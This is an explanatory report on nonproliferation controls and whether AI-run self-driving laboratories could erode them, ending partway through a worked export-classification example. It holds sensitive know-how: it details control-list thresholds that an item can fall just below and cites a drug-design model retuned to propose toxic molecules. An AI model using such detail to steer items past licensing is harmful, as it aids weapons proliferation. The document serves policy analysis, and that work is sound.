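# Nonproliferation controls and AI systems that design and make sensitive materials

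## What do nonproliferation controls restrict, and how could automated laboratories affect them?

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments pursue it through treaties and through controls on certain materials a weapons programme needs, the equipment that makes or processes them, and the know-how to use both. Related controls cover energetic materials, meaning explosives, propellants and similar substances that release stored chemical energy quickly. Nearly all of these things also have civilian uses. Quarries use explosives, power stations use uranium, and the chemical industry handles poisons by the tonne. Governments therefore mostly check who wants the items and for what purpose, rather than banning them.

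The main international arrangements took shape between 1970 and 1996, when finding a new material usually required long laboratory work by trained people. AI systems linked to laboratory robots have begun to change that. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the result guides the next choice. *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery* (Squires, 2026) describes how the US National Laboratory of the Rockies is automating linked laboratory tasks in this way to speed up its materials research. If such a laboratory can supply part of what a weapons programme once had to buy, learn or hire, controls on those activities may become less effective. How much less effective depends on which steps in a weapons programme the controls actually hinder.

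### Why the controls attach to physical things

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have traditionally depended on physical materials and equipment, specialised facilities and human expertise, as Bajema and Zarka (2025) observe in *Revolution or Evolution*, a study of AI and weapons proliferation for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Materials, equipment and facilities are well suited to regulation because they exist in definite amounts at definite places.

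Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, is especially difficult to produce. A state has to enrich uranium, or make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it from the spent fuel, and both routes need industrial plants with specialised parts. Officials can therefore check parts suppliers, ports, plants and storage sites. Chemicals and explosives are harder to control because there are a great many of them, chemists keep making new ones, and much of the equipment is ordinary. Governments still control them in the same way, by naming the substance or machine and requiring a licence for it.

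Knowledge is harder for officials to control than physical objects. Someone can send a copy of a file abroad in a second and keep the original, and no instrument can measure what an engineer has understood. Governments do restrict technical information, but they built the system around objects because they could count them.

### Export controls, safeguards and licences at home

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to every recipient, from sanctions, which target one state or buyer to change its behaviour. Communication can also count as an export. PNNL's *Export Controls*, a guide from a US government laboratory, warns the laboratory's staff that they export through electronic and voice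 messages and by talking at conferences.

Safeguards are inspections of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which says it aims to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what the state has reported, then check that the material is there by counting and weighing items, reading radiation detectors and sending samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because traces can reveal activity that the state never declared. Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and tamper-proof seals, according to its overview of the system. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks in the field.

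Nuclear inspections depend on speed and access. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month. By January 2026, it had told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material (IAEA, 2026). IAEA safeguards cover only uranium, plutonium and thorium, so they do not apply to a new explosive or poison.

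The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), a body of 48 nuclear exporters, describes export controls and safeguards as complementary. Safeguards inspectors verify what a state has declared, and export licensing officers try to keep materials and equipment from reaching a weapons programme. Neither does much to control a person who makes something and keeps it within the same country, which is a matter for domestic licensing. In the United States, a firm that makes or deals in explosives needs a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian holders of nuclear material. Various national laws cover toxic chemicals, and some of them implement the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Domestic licensing deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of proliferation, because an automated laboratory might allow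 someone to make domestically what they would otherwise have had to import.

### The supplier groups and Resolution 1540

Export controls would achieve little if a buyer whom one country refused could simply go to the next. Suppliers therefore coordinate. The oldest arrangement grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. In Article III.2 its members undertake not to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing weapons-usable kinds of it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase. Documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) recount how fifteen states began meeting in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. Five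 groups now do this kind of work:

- The Zangger Committee, with 39 members, interprets Article III.2 and keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment whose export triggers a demand for safeguards.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from 1975, after India's first nuclear test, keeps its own trigger list and a second list of dual-use items (those with both civilian and weapons uses), and covers technology as well as goods.
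- The Australia Group, which in 2026 comprised 42 countries and the European Union, covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, has 35 members and covers rockets and drones, above all those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, with their parts, software and technology.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms, military explosives among them, and related dual-use goods and technologies.

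None of the five groups can compel its members. They work by consensus, and each government writes the agreed lists into its own law. This process is slow, and politics has slowed it further. According to SIPRI, Russia has used its membership of three of the groups to veto additions to the lists. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook chapter, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports that a growing number of states have responded by adopting the blocked Wassenaar controls on their own, while the groups still agree on small updates. Any weakening of the controls attributed to AI has to be compared with the weakening caused by these political disputes, which is unrelated to automated laboratories.

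The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every state, whether or not it belongs to these groups. A state must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use them. It must also account for related materials and physically protect them in production, use, storage and transport. In addition, it must police its borders against trafficking and run export controls that include checks on the end user and penalties for violations. Chatham House, the British policy institute, points out that these domestic controls have to cover a state's own holdings as well as those of private firms.

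The resolution defines "related materials" as those that a relevant treaty or arrangement covers, or that appear on a national control list, and that could help to make or use one of these weapons. The duty to guard and license materials therefore does not extend to a substance that no treaty, arrangement or list covers, although the prohibition on the weapon itself applies whatever a non-state actor makes it from. The resolution concerns only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, so a conventional explosive with no link to them falls under national law and, for exports, mainly under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

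### Three barriers

Nonproliferation controls rely on three barriers. The first is limited access to items, meaning the material, its ingredients, the equipment and the facility. The second is limited access to what export law calls "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The third is the need for human expertise, including tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey.

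Nonproliferation controls restrict items more directly than information or expertise. Governments control items through licences, inspections and seizures. They can control information only when someone passes it on, and they can do very little once it is public. The controls hardly affect expertise. A government can require a licence for training or technical help, but the system mostly relies on the assumption that skilled people are scarce and slow to train, which was true without legislation. A laboratory run by software and robots casts doubt on that assumption most clearly.

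### What an automated laboratory does, stage by stage

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes research as a cycle in which researchers form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the data and start again. Automated systems take over parts of that cycle. To show how this could affect weapons controls, the table below divides the cycle into smaller stages and adds the step from a laboratory sample to a useful quantity. The right-hand column gives the barrier that automating each stage might lower if it worked well.

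| Stage | What happens | Barrier it might lower |
|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | A person states the properties wanted and the limits of the search | Very little; this still takes judgement |
| Propose | Software generates candidate materials | Information |
| Predict | Models estimate how each candidate would behave and discard most of them | Information, some expertise |
| Plan | Software works out ingredients and steps | Information and expertise; perhaps items, since the plan settles what the maker must obtain |
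| Make | Robots carry out the steps | Expertise; also items, if the user works through somebody else's laboratory |
| Measure | Instruments test the sample and software interprets the data | Expertise; items, on the same condition |
| Repeat | The result guides the next attempt | Expertise, which people otherwise build up by trial and error |
| Scale up | A larger plant produces useful quantities | Little directly; this needs feedstock, plant and people |

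Automated laboratories still need people. Tobias and Wahab grade them on a five-level scale borrowed from self-driving cars. Most of today's systems are at Level 3, where they run repeated cycles and need a person only when something goes wrong. At Level 4 the system also revises its hypotheses, but a scientist still supplies the initial goals and plans. At Level 5 a person would set only a broad research goal, and nobody had built such a laboratory when the review appeared in July 2025. Tobias and Wahab also note that robots almost never do anything physically impossible for a human worker. Their advantages are speed, repeatability and long hours, so at the "make" stage they replace skilled manual work but don't make new kinds of chemistry possible.

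The early stages of materials discovery have advanced fastest. In *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs*, Yang expects AI models to produce large numbers of promising candidates, with real-world testing as the bottleneck. A list of untested candidates provides little weapons capability by itself. Yang wants governments to build more self-driving laboratories because they would relieve this bottleneck. For the same reason, they are the part of the pipeline that nonproliferation officials have most cause to watch.

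The items barrier looks most vulnerable where customers can hire a laboratory. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) consider a state or group that uses one instead of building its own facility, either because it lacks equipment for a chemical or biological weapons programme or because it wants to hide its work. They judge that in most cases this would help only with certain steps of a programme, but that the limited screening now in place might not deter a customer who can conceal their identity and purpose.

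### Two versions of the claim

The claim that automated laboratories weaken nonproliferation controls has two versions, and people who argue about it often switch between them. In the strong version, a group could make a usable material without being stopped at any stage by a licence requirement, an inspection or a shortage of skill. Bajema and Zarka list something close to this among the possible consequences of AI, namely new pathways to weapons that "bypass traditional controls and monitoring systems". In the weak version, the controls still work but cause less delay, so that a programme which might have taken ten years takes seven, and other governments have less time to notice and respond.

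Bajema and Zarka's own view is closer to the weak version. They conclude that AI is bringing a period of evolution in weapons proliferation that needs close monitoring, but not yet a revolution. Because there are few historical cases to study, they relied on a year of surveys, interviews and a workshop in which specialists who advise governments looked five to ten years ahead. Their conclusion is therefore informed judgement, and it dates from September 2025, which is a while ago in this field.

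Automation shortens a programme only if it speeds up a step that determines the total time, so showing that it speeds up one step isn't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme needs four years to obtain its material and two years to train its staff. If it does both at once, the whole effort takes four years, and an AI system that halves the training time saves nothing. If the staff must finish training before they can start on the material, the same system cuts the total from six years to five.

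For a nuclear weapon, the main delay is probably in getting fissile material, which design software cannot make from another element. The ingredients for explosives and toxic chemicals are generally more ordinary, so information and skill plausibly account for more of the delay, and automation could reduce more of it. A claim about automation's effect could therefore easily be true of one class of material and false of another.

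## What have automated laboratories been shown to design and make?

Reports on AI and materials often use the word "discovery" whether a research group has calculated that a material should be stable, made a small sample of it, or learned to produce it by the kilogram. A computer can repeat the calculation for millions of candidates, but making a sample requires ingredients, equipment and a recipe that works, and production requires a plant. The distinction is important for nonproliferation because controls on physical items can do little until someone tries to make something.

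### Design on a computer

Design has advanced furthest. The standard database of known inorganic crystals holds about 200,000 entries, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME project had predicted up to 2.2 million new crystals. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, reports that Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were all at once novel, credible and useful.

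Later systems also do some of the work around prediction that specialists used to do. In July 2026 Chinese researchers announced ElementsClaw, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a series of steps) that looks for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. According to Zhao's report in the Chinese science press, *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (2026), it screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of processor time and picked out 68,000 candidates. The researchers made four of them and confirmed that all four superconduct, while the rest remain predictions. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a complex kind of materials simulation from start to finish, so that more scientists can use it.

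Finding a way to make a proposed material is much harder to automate than proposing it. In its *Material Discovery Bench* test, the company Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven found new materials by calculation, and the best averaged four per run, but the company lists a plausible way to make only one of all the materials they found. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which tests language models on 240 syntheses, concludes that the bottleneck has moved from proposing compounds to making them. It notes that chemists have no robust simulation of solid-state synthesis, the method of heating mixed powders until they react.

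The best-known experiment on misuse also stopped at design. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins took a drug-design model that normally penalises predicted toxicity and changed the scoring so that the model favoured it. The model produced about 40,000 candidate molecules, which is good evidence that a list of candidates is easy to generate. The researchers made none of them, so the experiment does not show how many a chemist could make or how many would behave as predicted.

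### The A-Lab, its critics and the correction

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to try to make materials that had been predicted computationally. Outsiders have examined its first results unusually closely. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of inorganic compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. One machine-learning model chose ingredients by analogy with published syntheses of similar materials, and another chose a heating temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, loaded the furnaces, ground up the product and passed it to an X-ray instrument. Software then compared the measured X-ray pattern with the one predicted for the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, a planning algorithm used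 the failed attempt to choose new ingredients.

The original article reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and 43 after some human help. The corrected article reports 36 of 57. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target. For 30 of the 36 compounds, a recipe based on the published literature was enough. The planning algorithm found recipes for the other six, for which the initial attempts had failed completely. Recipes also worked more often when the literature described a compound closely related to the target. The laboratory therefore worked best near published chemistry, which is relevant to how far it might lower the information barrier.

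Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, examined all 43 claimed products and concluded that none was new. Their main objection concerns disorder, which occurs in many real materials when two elements share the same set of crystal positions at random. Prediction databases list ordered versions, with each element in its own places, because the calculations need a definite atom at every position. A database can therefore present a material as new when chemists have long known its disordered form. Leeman and colleagues judged this likely for two thirds of the claimed successes. In other cases, they thought known compounds, or mixtures of them, explained the X-ray pattern better. They were impressed by the robotics but put much of the blame on automated X-ray analysis, which they considered not yet reliable.

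In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and marked four as inconclusive.

Part of the dispute remains open because the corrected article counts a synthesis as successful if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues treated many disordered versions as known materials. The two groups could agree on what such a sample contains and still disagree about whether making it was a discovery. They also disagree about whether some samples contain the target at all.

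A weapons programme could benefit from a laboratory that reliably made materials already known to be useful, even if none of them were new. The A-Lab did make many of its targets, with robots doing the manual work. But a weapons programme would also need to know what it had made, which in the A-Lab's case took outside experts, a second analysis by hand and more than two years.

### Language models as planners

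Researchers have since handed more of the planning to language models. An early example was Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2023. According to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), it linked OpenAI's GPT-4 to internet search, instrument manuals, code and laboratory robots. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says it both designed and performed chemistry tasks. The software made the decisions, but people still moved sample plates between instruments. A later system, ChemAgents, carried out six multi-step tasks and then a seventh in a different laboratory. Xu and colleagues regard this as proof that it can execute prescribed tasks, but not as independent confirmation of what it made.

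*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such a system divides its work with people. It describes a successor to the A-Lab, a robotic production line connected to agents built on GPT-5. The line sits inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box so that it can handle materials that air would spoil. One agent looked for odd results and proposed experiments to explain them. Another looked for patterns across all the results and tested them on new combinations of elements. In 53 days at the end of 2025, the team made and measured 352 samples from one family of battery materials. People designed the first 77 and another 12 along the way, and the agents proposed the other 263.

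Only one of the agents' first 75 samples met the team's standard for both purity and conductivity, and only four of their last 75 did. Fei and colleagues describe this as a fourfold improvement, but with counts this small, luck could account for much of it. None of the 77 samples designed by people met the standard, but the comparison isn't fair because the team chose those samples partly to test the equipment and to give the agents starting data. Even at the end, the agents could not remove an impurity from one of the best materials without losing its conductivity.

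People still carried out several steps, including sealing the samples for X-ray analysis, and the measurements were only partly automatic. Fei and colleagues believe full automation was technically feasible, but say they avoided it for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility. Another laboratory could therefore choose to automate some of the remaining human work. Heating also slowed the process, taking most of a day per batch, while each robotic step took well under an hour. The stronger models OpenAI has released since would probably choose better experiments, but they would not speed up the heating.

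*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, a system that ran 18 experiments on growing thin films of a well-known battery material. Its main product was a written explanation of how the process works. SynAgent tested conditions it predicted would fail as well as those it predicted would succeed, and it found the narrow range in which good films grow. People usually acquire this kind of knowledge through practice. However, 18 experiments on a familiar material are a modest test, and a single measure of film quality is far easier to learn from than the many requirements of a finished product.

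Two other systems widen the range of physical work that can be automated. MINERVA, at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing, makes, purifies and measures seven materials from five quite different classes. Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle (2025), in *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis*, describe all three steps as fully automated. Other platforms leave purification to people. Xu and colleagues report that researchers using RoboChem, which optimises light-driven reactions, still prepare the starting solutions and isolate the products. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe agents that write new robot skills and procedures when a laboratory lacks them. The agents completed an experiment with 19 robotic stages in a tray of 96 small wells, with researchers setting the goals and approving the plans. If this approach spreads, changing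 what an automated laboratory can do will take less specialist engineering than it does now.

Companies are also raising money to build automated discovery laboratories. Lila Sciences has raised about $500 million and Periodic Labs $300 million, according to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026). The roadmap also describes commercial cloud laboratories as a credible way to run experiments remotely. Several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence, so outsiders know less about what their laboratories can do than about the abilities of the university systems.

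### Narrow chemistry, stuck robots and human checks

Each of these laboratories works within a range set by people. The first A-Lab handled its samples in open air, so its builders excluded every target they expected to react with air or moisture. Its successor overcame that limit for one family of materials. King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that operates "within a defined experimental domain".

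Software that picks targets by how easy they look to make also tends to stay close to known chemistry. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports failed syntheses for 56% of the candidates tried. Most of the successes had the same crystal structure as a known compound, and many were not new. This matters more to someone who hopes to find an unlisted material than to someone who wants a known one.

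Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that a jammed rack, a spill or an empty ingredient container can stop the A-Lab. The system then alerts a graduate student, who logs in, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had people fix similar problems by steering a robot arm from a distance. They finished an interrupted transfer, replaced a missing holder and picked up a dropped vial. Such small mishaps stop the work because robot arms often depend on every object being exactly where the program expects it. Wu and colleagues nevertheless place the A-Lab at Level 4 of the five-level autonomy scale, so a laboratory can be rated highly autonomous and still rely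 on people to fix faults.

Sisson puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, a figure that also needs some care. The lab averaged about 21 experiments a day in its 2023 campaign and about seven in its 2025 campaign. At those rates, the figure implies that a human chemist completes one experiment every five to fifteen days. The lab runs through the night and may have become faster since, but the multiple depends heavily on which human tasks the comparison includes.

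The limit specialists now stress most is checking results. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that generating a candidate discovery has become easier than verifying one. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case in which an AI system had made a new discovery and confirmed it experimentally from start to finish. The systems that reasoned most independently relied on people to run the experiments, and those that made the most by themselves had faced challenges over whether their products were new.

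A weapons programme would need to know that a batch was pure, stable and safe to handle, even though it would not have to meet a journal's standard of novelty. Errors like those that led to the A-Lab's correction would have worse consequences in such a programme, because a mistake with an explosive or a poison could kill the people working on it.

### From a sample to a useful quantity

Automated laboratories mostly make very small amounts of material. The A-Lab is unusual in producing several grams at a time, enough to test a material in a device. Even if each of its 353 experiments had yielded five grams of its target, the campaign would have produced less than two kilograms, spread over 57 compounds.

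Making a material in larger amounts takes more than repeating the same steps in a larger vessel. Doubling a container's width, depth and height multiplies its volume by eight but the area of its walls by only four, so a reaction's heat has less wall per kilogram to escape through. Mixing becomes less even, and impurities that a researcher could ignore in a crucible may build up. Industry employs process chemists to deal with these problems. The University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* describes a platform, published in 2026, on which a mobile robot helps with this work for medicines and farm chemicals. It is the closest of these systems to production, but it automates only part of working out a process, not the production itself.

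Making fissile material by enrichment means changing uranium's proportions of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. Mixing and heating powders, as the A-Lab does, leaves those proportions practically unchanged. But the alloys and fibres in nuclear equipment are made by ordinary metallurgy and chemistry, and are much closer to what automated laboratories already study.

### What governments have announced

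The largest public programme is the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as a national effort to speed up discovery with AI, to which the SLAC accelerator laboratory contributes facilities and data. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues believe it has put autonomous experimentation at the centre of US federal science strategy.

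The presidential order that launched the Mission named nuclear energy and critical materials among its priority fields. It also required the department to review robotic laboratories and production facilities that could carry out AI-directed experiments and manufacturing. The department's announcement added national-security aims, including the reliability of the US nuclear stockpile and faster development of defence materials.

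These documents set out intentions, and neither the announcement nor the order reports that an automated laboratory has made an explosive or processed fissile material. The announcement's materials for defence could include explosives, but it does not mention them specifically. Livermore, which helps to design US nuclear weapons, tested its published rescue system on glass vials. Wu and colleagues note that remote handling, which keeps people away from dangerous materials, is well established in nuclear operations. Governments keep much of their weapons research secret, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence about what their laboratories can do.

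### Which stages have been demonstrated

The table grades the stages of the pipeline on published results for civilian materials.

| Stage | Public evidence | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and predict candidates | Demonstrated | Millions of candidates, nearly all of them never made |
| Plan a synthesis | Partly demonstrated | Works best close to published chemistry; 30% of the A-Lab's recipes produced their target |
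| Make a small sample | Demonstrated in narrow ranges | Powders, thin films, nanomaterials and some solution chemistry, with people on hand for faults |
| Measure and identify it | Partly demonstrated | Good for single properties; experts still check what the product is |
| Learn from results and repeat | Demonstrated for fixed goals | Low hit rates on hard problems |
| Make and confirm a new discovery without people | No verified case | Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, as of July 2026 |
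| Develop a larger-scale process | Partly demonstrated | Robotic help with process chemistry for medicines and farm chemicals |
| Go from a design to production in quantity without people | No public evidence | None of the systems above has attempted it |

There is much less evidence for sensitive materials. Urbina and colleagues got as far as designing toxic molecules, and none of the published systems described here has made a chemical weapon, an explosive or fissile material. Their builders were working on batteries, catalysts, medicines and electronics, and did not try to make sensitive materials. Robots can weigh, mix and heat ingredients in the same way whatever the product is for, so the same methods might work for some sensitive materials, but nobody has shown publicly how well.

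## How does a control list decide that an item needs a licence?

An automated laboratory consists mostly of robot arms, furnaces and measuring instruments, and manufacturers sell all of these across borders. An exporter finds out whether an item needs a licence mainly by checking a control list. The nuclear lists are a good example because they use every common way of telling a sensitive item from an ordinary one.

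### From a treaty phrase to a trigger list

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is easy to apply to nuclear material, because a chemist can identify uranium, thorium or plutonium. It is much harder to apply to equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for fissile material, because a pump for a nuclear plant may look like one for a dairy.

The suppliers who met under Claude Zangger wrote out what they thought the phrase covered. By 1974 they had agreed two memoranda, according to the committee's papers in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection. Memorandum A defines the nuclear materials. Memorandum B lists reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, other equipment, and some non-nuclear materials that reactors need. An annex describes the entries in detail. Together the memoranda make up the committee's trigger list.

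The committee set three conditions for exports to a state that has no nuclear weapons and has not joined the treaty. The buyer must not divert the nuclear material involved to weapons, must accept IAEA safeguards, and must not pass the items on to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards too.

The committee has expanded the annex as technology has developed. In 1984 it added detail on gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning, to reflect the previous decade's developments. In 1994 it added equipment for several other enrichment methods, including lasers. Some changes narrow the list. In November 2025 the committee clarified that heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, is controlled only when it is exported for use in a reactor.

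The phrase "especially designed or prepared" still has no short definition after fifty years. The US Department of Energy acknowledges this in a guide and stresses the word "or". An item can qualify because somebody designed it for nuclear work or because somebody adapted an ordinary item for it. Two pumps from the same production line can therefore have different legal status if the manufacturer modified one for a reprocessing plant.

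### Two lists with different conditions

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists cover technology, such as the design information for a reactor, and dual-use equipment, which Article III.2 does not cover. The group's trigger list is close to the Zangger Committee's but includes the related technology, and its dual-use list dates from 1992.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) explains why the Nuclear Suppliers Group added its dual-use list. In the early 1990s, evidence emerged that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought dual-use items that the group's guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the trigger list. The group responded by controlling some of the tools used to make trigger-list items, as well as the items themselves. The document does not name the state, but the description fits Iraq, whose secret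 programme inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The case is probably the closest historical parallel to the worry about automated laboratories, since the buyer made controlled items instead of importing them.

The group calls its trigger list "illustrative", so a government can apply the controls to an item that serves the same function as the listed examples even if no entry describes it exactly. It calls its dual-use list "definitive". Those entries are narrow and technical, and an item outside the stated limits is not on the list.

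The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) sets conditions for exporting trigger-list items. The recipient's government must formally promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosive and must protect it physically. A state without nuclear weapons must normally also have accepted IAEA safeguards on all its current and future peaceful nuclear material. If the recipient passes the item on, the next recipient must make the same promises. Even when a buyer meets every condition, the supplier should refuse unless it is satisfied that the export would not contribute to proliferation. Enrichment and reprocessing equipment carries further conditions, and for an enrichment plant the supplier should seek a binding undertaking not to enrich uranium above 20%.

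For dual-use items, the end user gives most of the information. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) call for the end user to state what the item is for and where it will be. The supplier should also obtain an assurance that neither the item nor any replica of it will contribute to a nuclear explosive or to uninspected work on nuclear fuel. Licensing officers then consider whether the item suits the stated use, whether that use makes sense for that buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of secret or illegal purchasing. Safeguards in the recipient state count in the buyer's favour but are not strictly required, whereas they normally are for items on the trigger list.

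Exporters usually look items up in a national list rather than in these documents. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) merges the nuclear entries with those of the other supplier groups and marks each with a letter for its origin, such as T for the trigger list and N for the nuclear dual-use list. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items, and the Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology and assistance.

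### Four ways to identify an item

Control rules identify an item by its name, its measured properties, the purpose its maker designed it for, or the use its buyer intends. These tests differ mainly in what the exporter has to know.

| Test | Example | What the exporter must know |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Plutonium | What the item is |
| Measured property | A milling machine that positions its tool to better than 6 micrometres | How the item performs, by an agreed method of measurement |
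| Design | A vessel especially designed or prepared to hold a reactor core | What the maker designed or adapted it for |
| Intended use | An unlisted item that the buyer wants for a nuclear weapons programme | What the buyer plans to do with it |

The simplest test is whether the list names the item. If a dual-use entry names an item without any specification, it covers every variety of that item, new or second-hand. This test works only for things that already have names, so newly invented materials are a separate problem.

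Measured properties allow finer distinctions, but only if everyone measures in the same way. For machine tools, the Nuclear Suppliers Group specifies an international standard and requires the tester to keep the machine and the measuring equipment at the same temperature for 12 hours beforehand. Instead of testing every machine, a manufacturer can test five of one model and use the average, if the national authority accepts it. If a model falls just outside the limits, the manufacturer should reconfirm the figure every 18 months. With these rules, exporters in Japan and Germany should reach the same answer about the same machine.

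The design test depends on the item's history, and the evidence for that is in drawings, contracts and correspondence. A manufacturer has these records but a second-hand dealer may not, so two honest exporters could classify the same object differently.

Many entries combine several tests. The trigger list controls graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor, only if its purity and density exceed set levels, the quantity is more than a kilogram, and it is intended for use in a reactor. The government decides whether an export meets the reactor-use condition. Without that condition, the entry would also cover graphite of the same grade intended for other uses.

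The catch-all control, which the group added to its guidelines in 2004, also applies a test of intended use to items that appear on no list. Under the guidelines, governments should require a licence for any unlisted item that is or may be intended, even in part, for a "nuclear explosive activity", which includes research and design as well as manufacture. National laws generally require exporters to get a licence if they know of the weapons use or the government tells them about it, and some laws also cover suspicion. The government's power to notify exporters is important because its intelligence agencies may know things about a buyer that no seller could find out.

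### One workstation and four tests

Suppose a company makes an automated workstation for chemistry departments. Inside a nitrogen-filled cabinet, a robot arm weighs powders, heats them in a small induction furnace and puts the product under an X-ray instrument. Software reads the result and chooses the next recipe. A university abroad orders one for battery research, and the company's export manager checks it against the two nuclear lists. A real exporter would also need to check other supplier groups' lists, some of which cover chemical equipment.

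Neither nuclear list names automated laboratories, but the manager also has to check the components. The dual-use list has an entry for robots, and the arm meets its definition because it is programmable, can do several kinds of task, moves in three dimensions and has at least three motors that correct their own position. The UK government uses almost the same definition. However, the entry controls only robots that also have a particular property or design.

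Some entries depend on a measured property. The robots entry covers arms "specially designed or rated" to survive a radiation dose above 50,000 gray, roughly ten thousand times the dose that would kill a person. This arm has no such rating. The dual-use list also controls induction furnaces with a vacuum or inert atmosphere if they can operate above 850°C, have coils no more than 600 millimetres across and are designed for at least 5 kilowatts of power. The workstation's furnace reaches 1,000°C and its coil is narrow enough, but it is designed for only 2 kilowatts, so the entry does not apply.

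A larger model with a 10-kilowatt furnace would meet all three. The manager could not then assume that the workstation needs no licence because it is unlisted as a whole. Under the guidelines, the controls still apply to a listed component inside an unlisted machine if it is the machine's principal element and a buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Governments consider quantity, value and the know-how involved when deciding whether a component is the principal element. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the furnace qualifies, since the workstation also contains a robot and an X-ray instrument.

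**Design.** The company designed the workstation for battery research. The robots entry expressly excludes robots designed for non-nuclear industrial work, such as those in car paint-spraying booths. But if a customer ordered a version with an arm specially designed to meet national safety standards for handling high explosives, the entry would cover that arm, even if it moved exactly as before. A version adapted to cut up spent fuel in a reprocessing plant could come under the trigger list.

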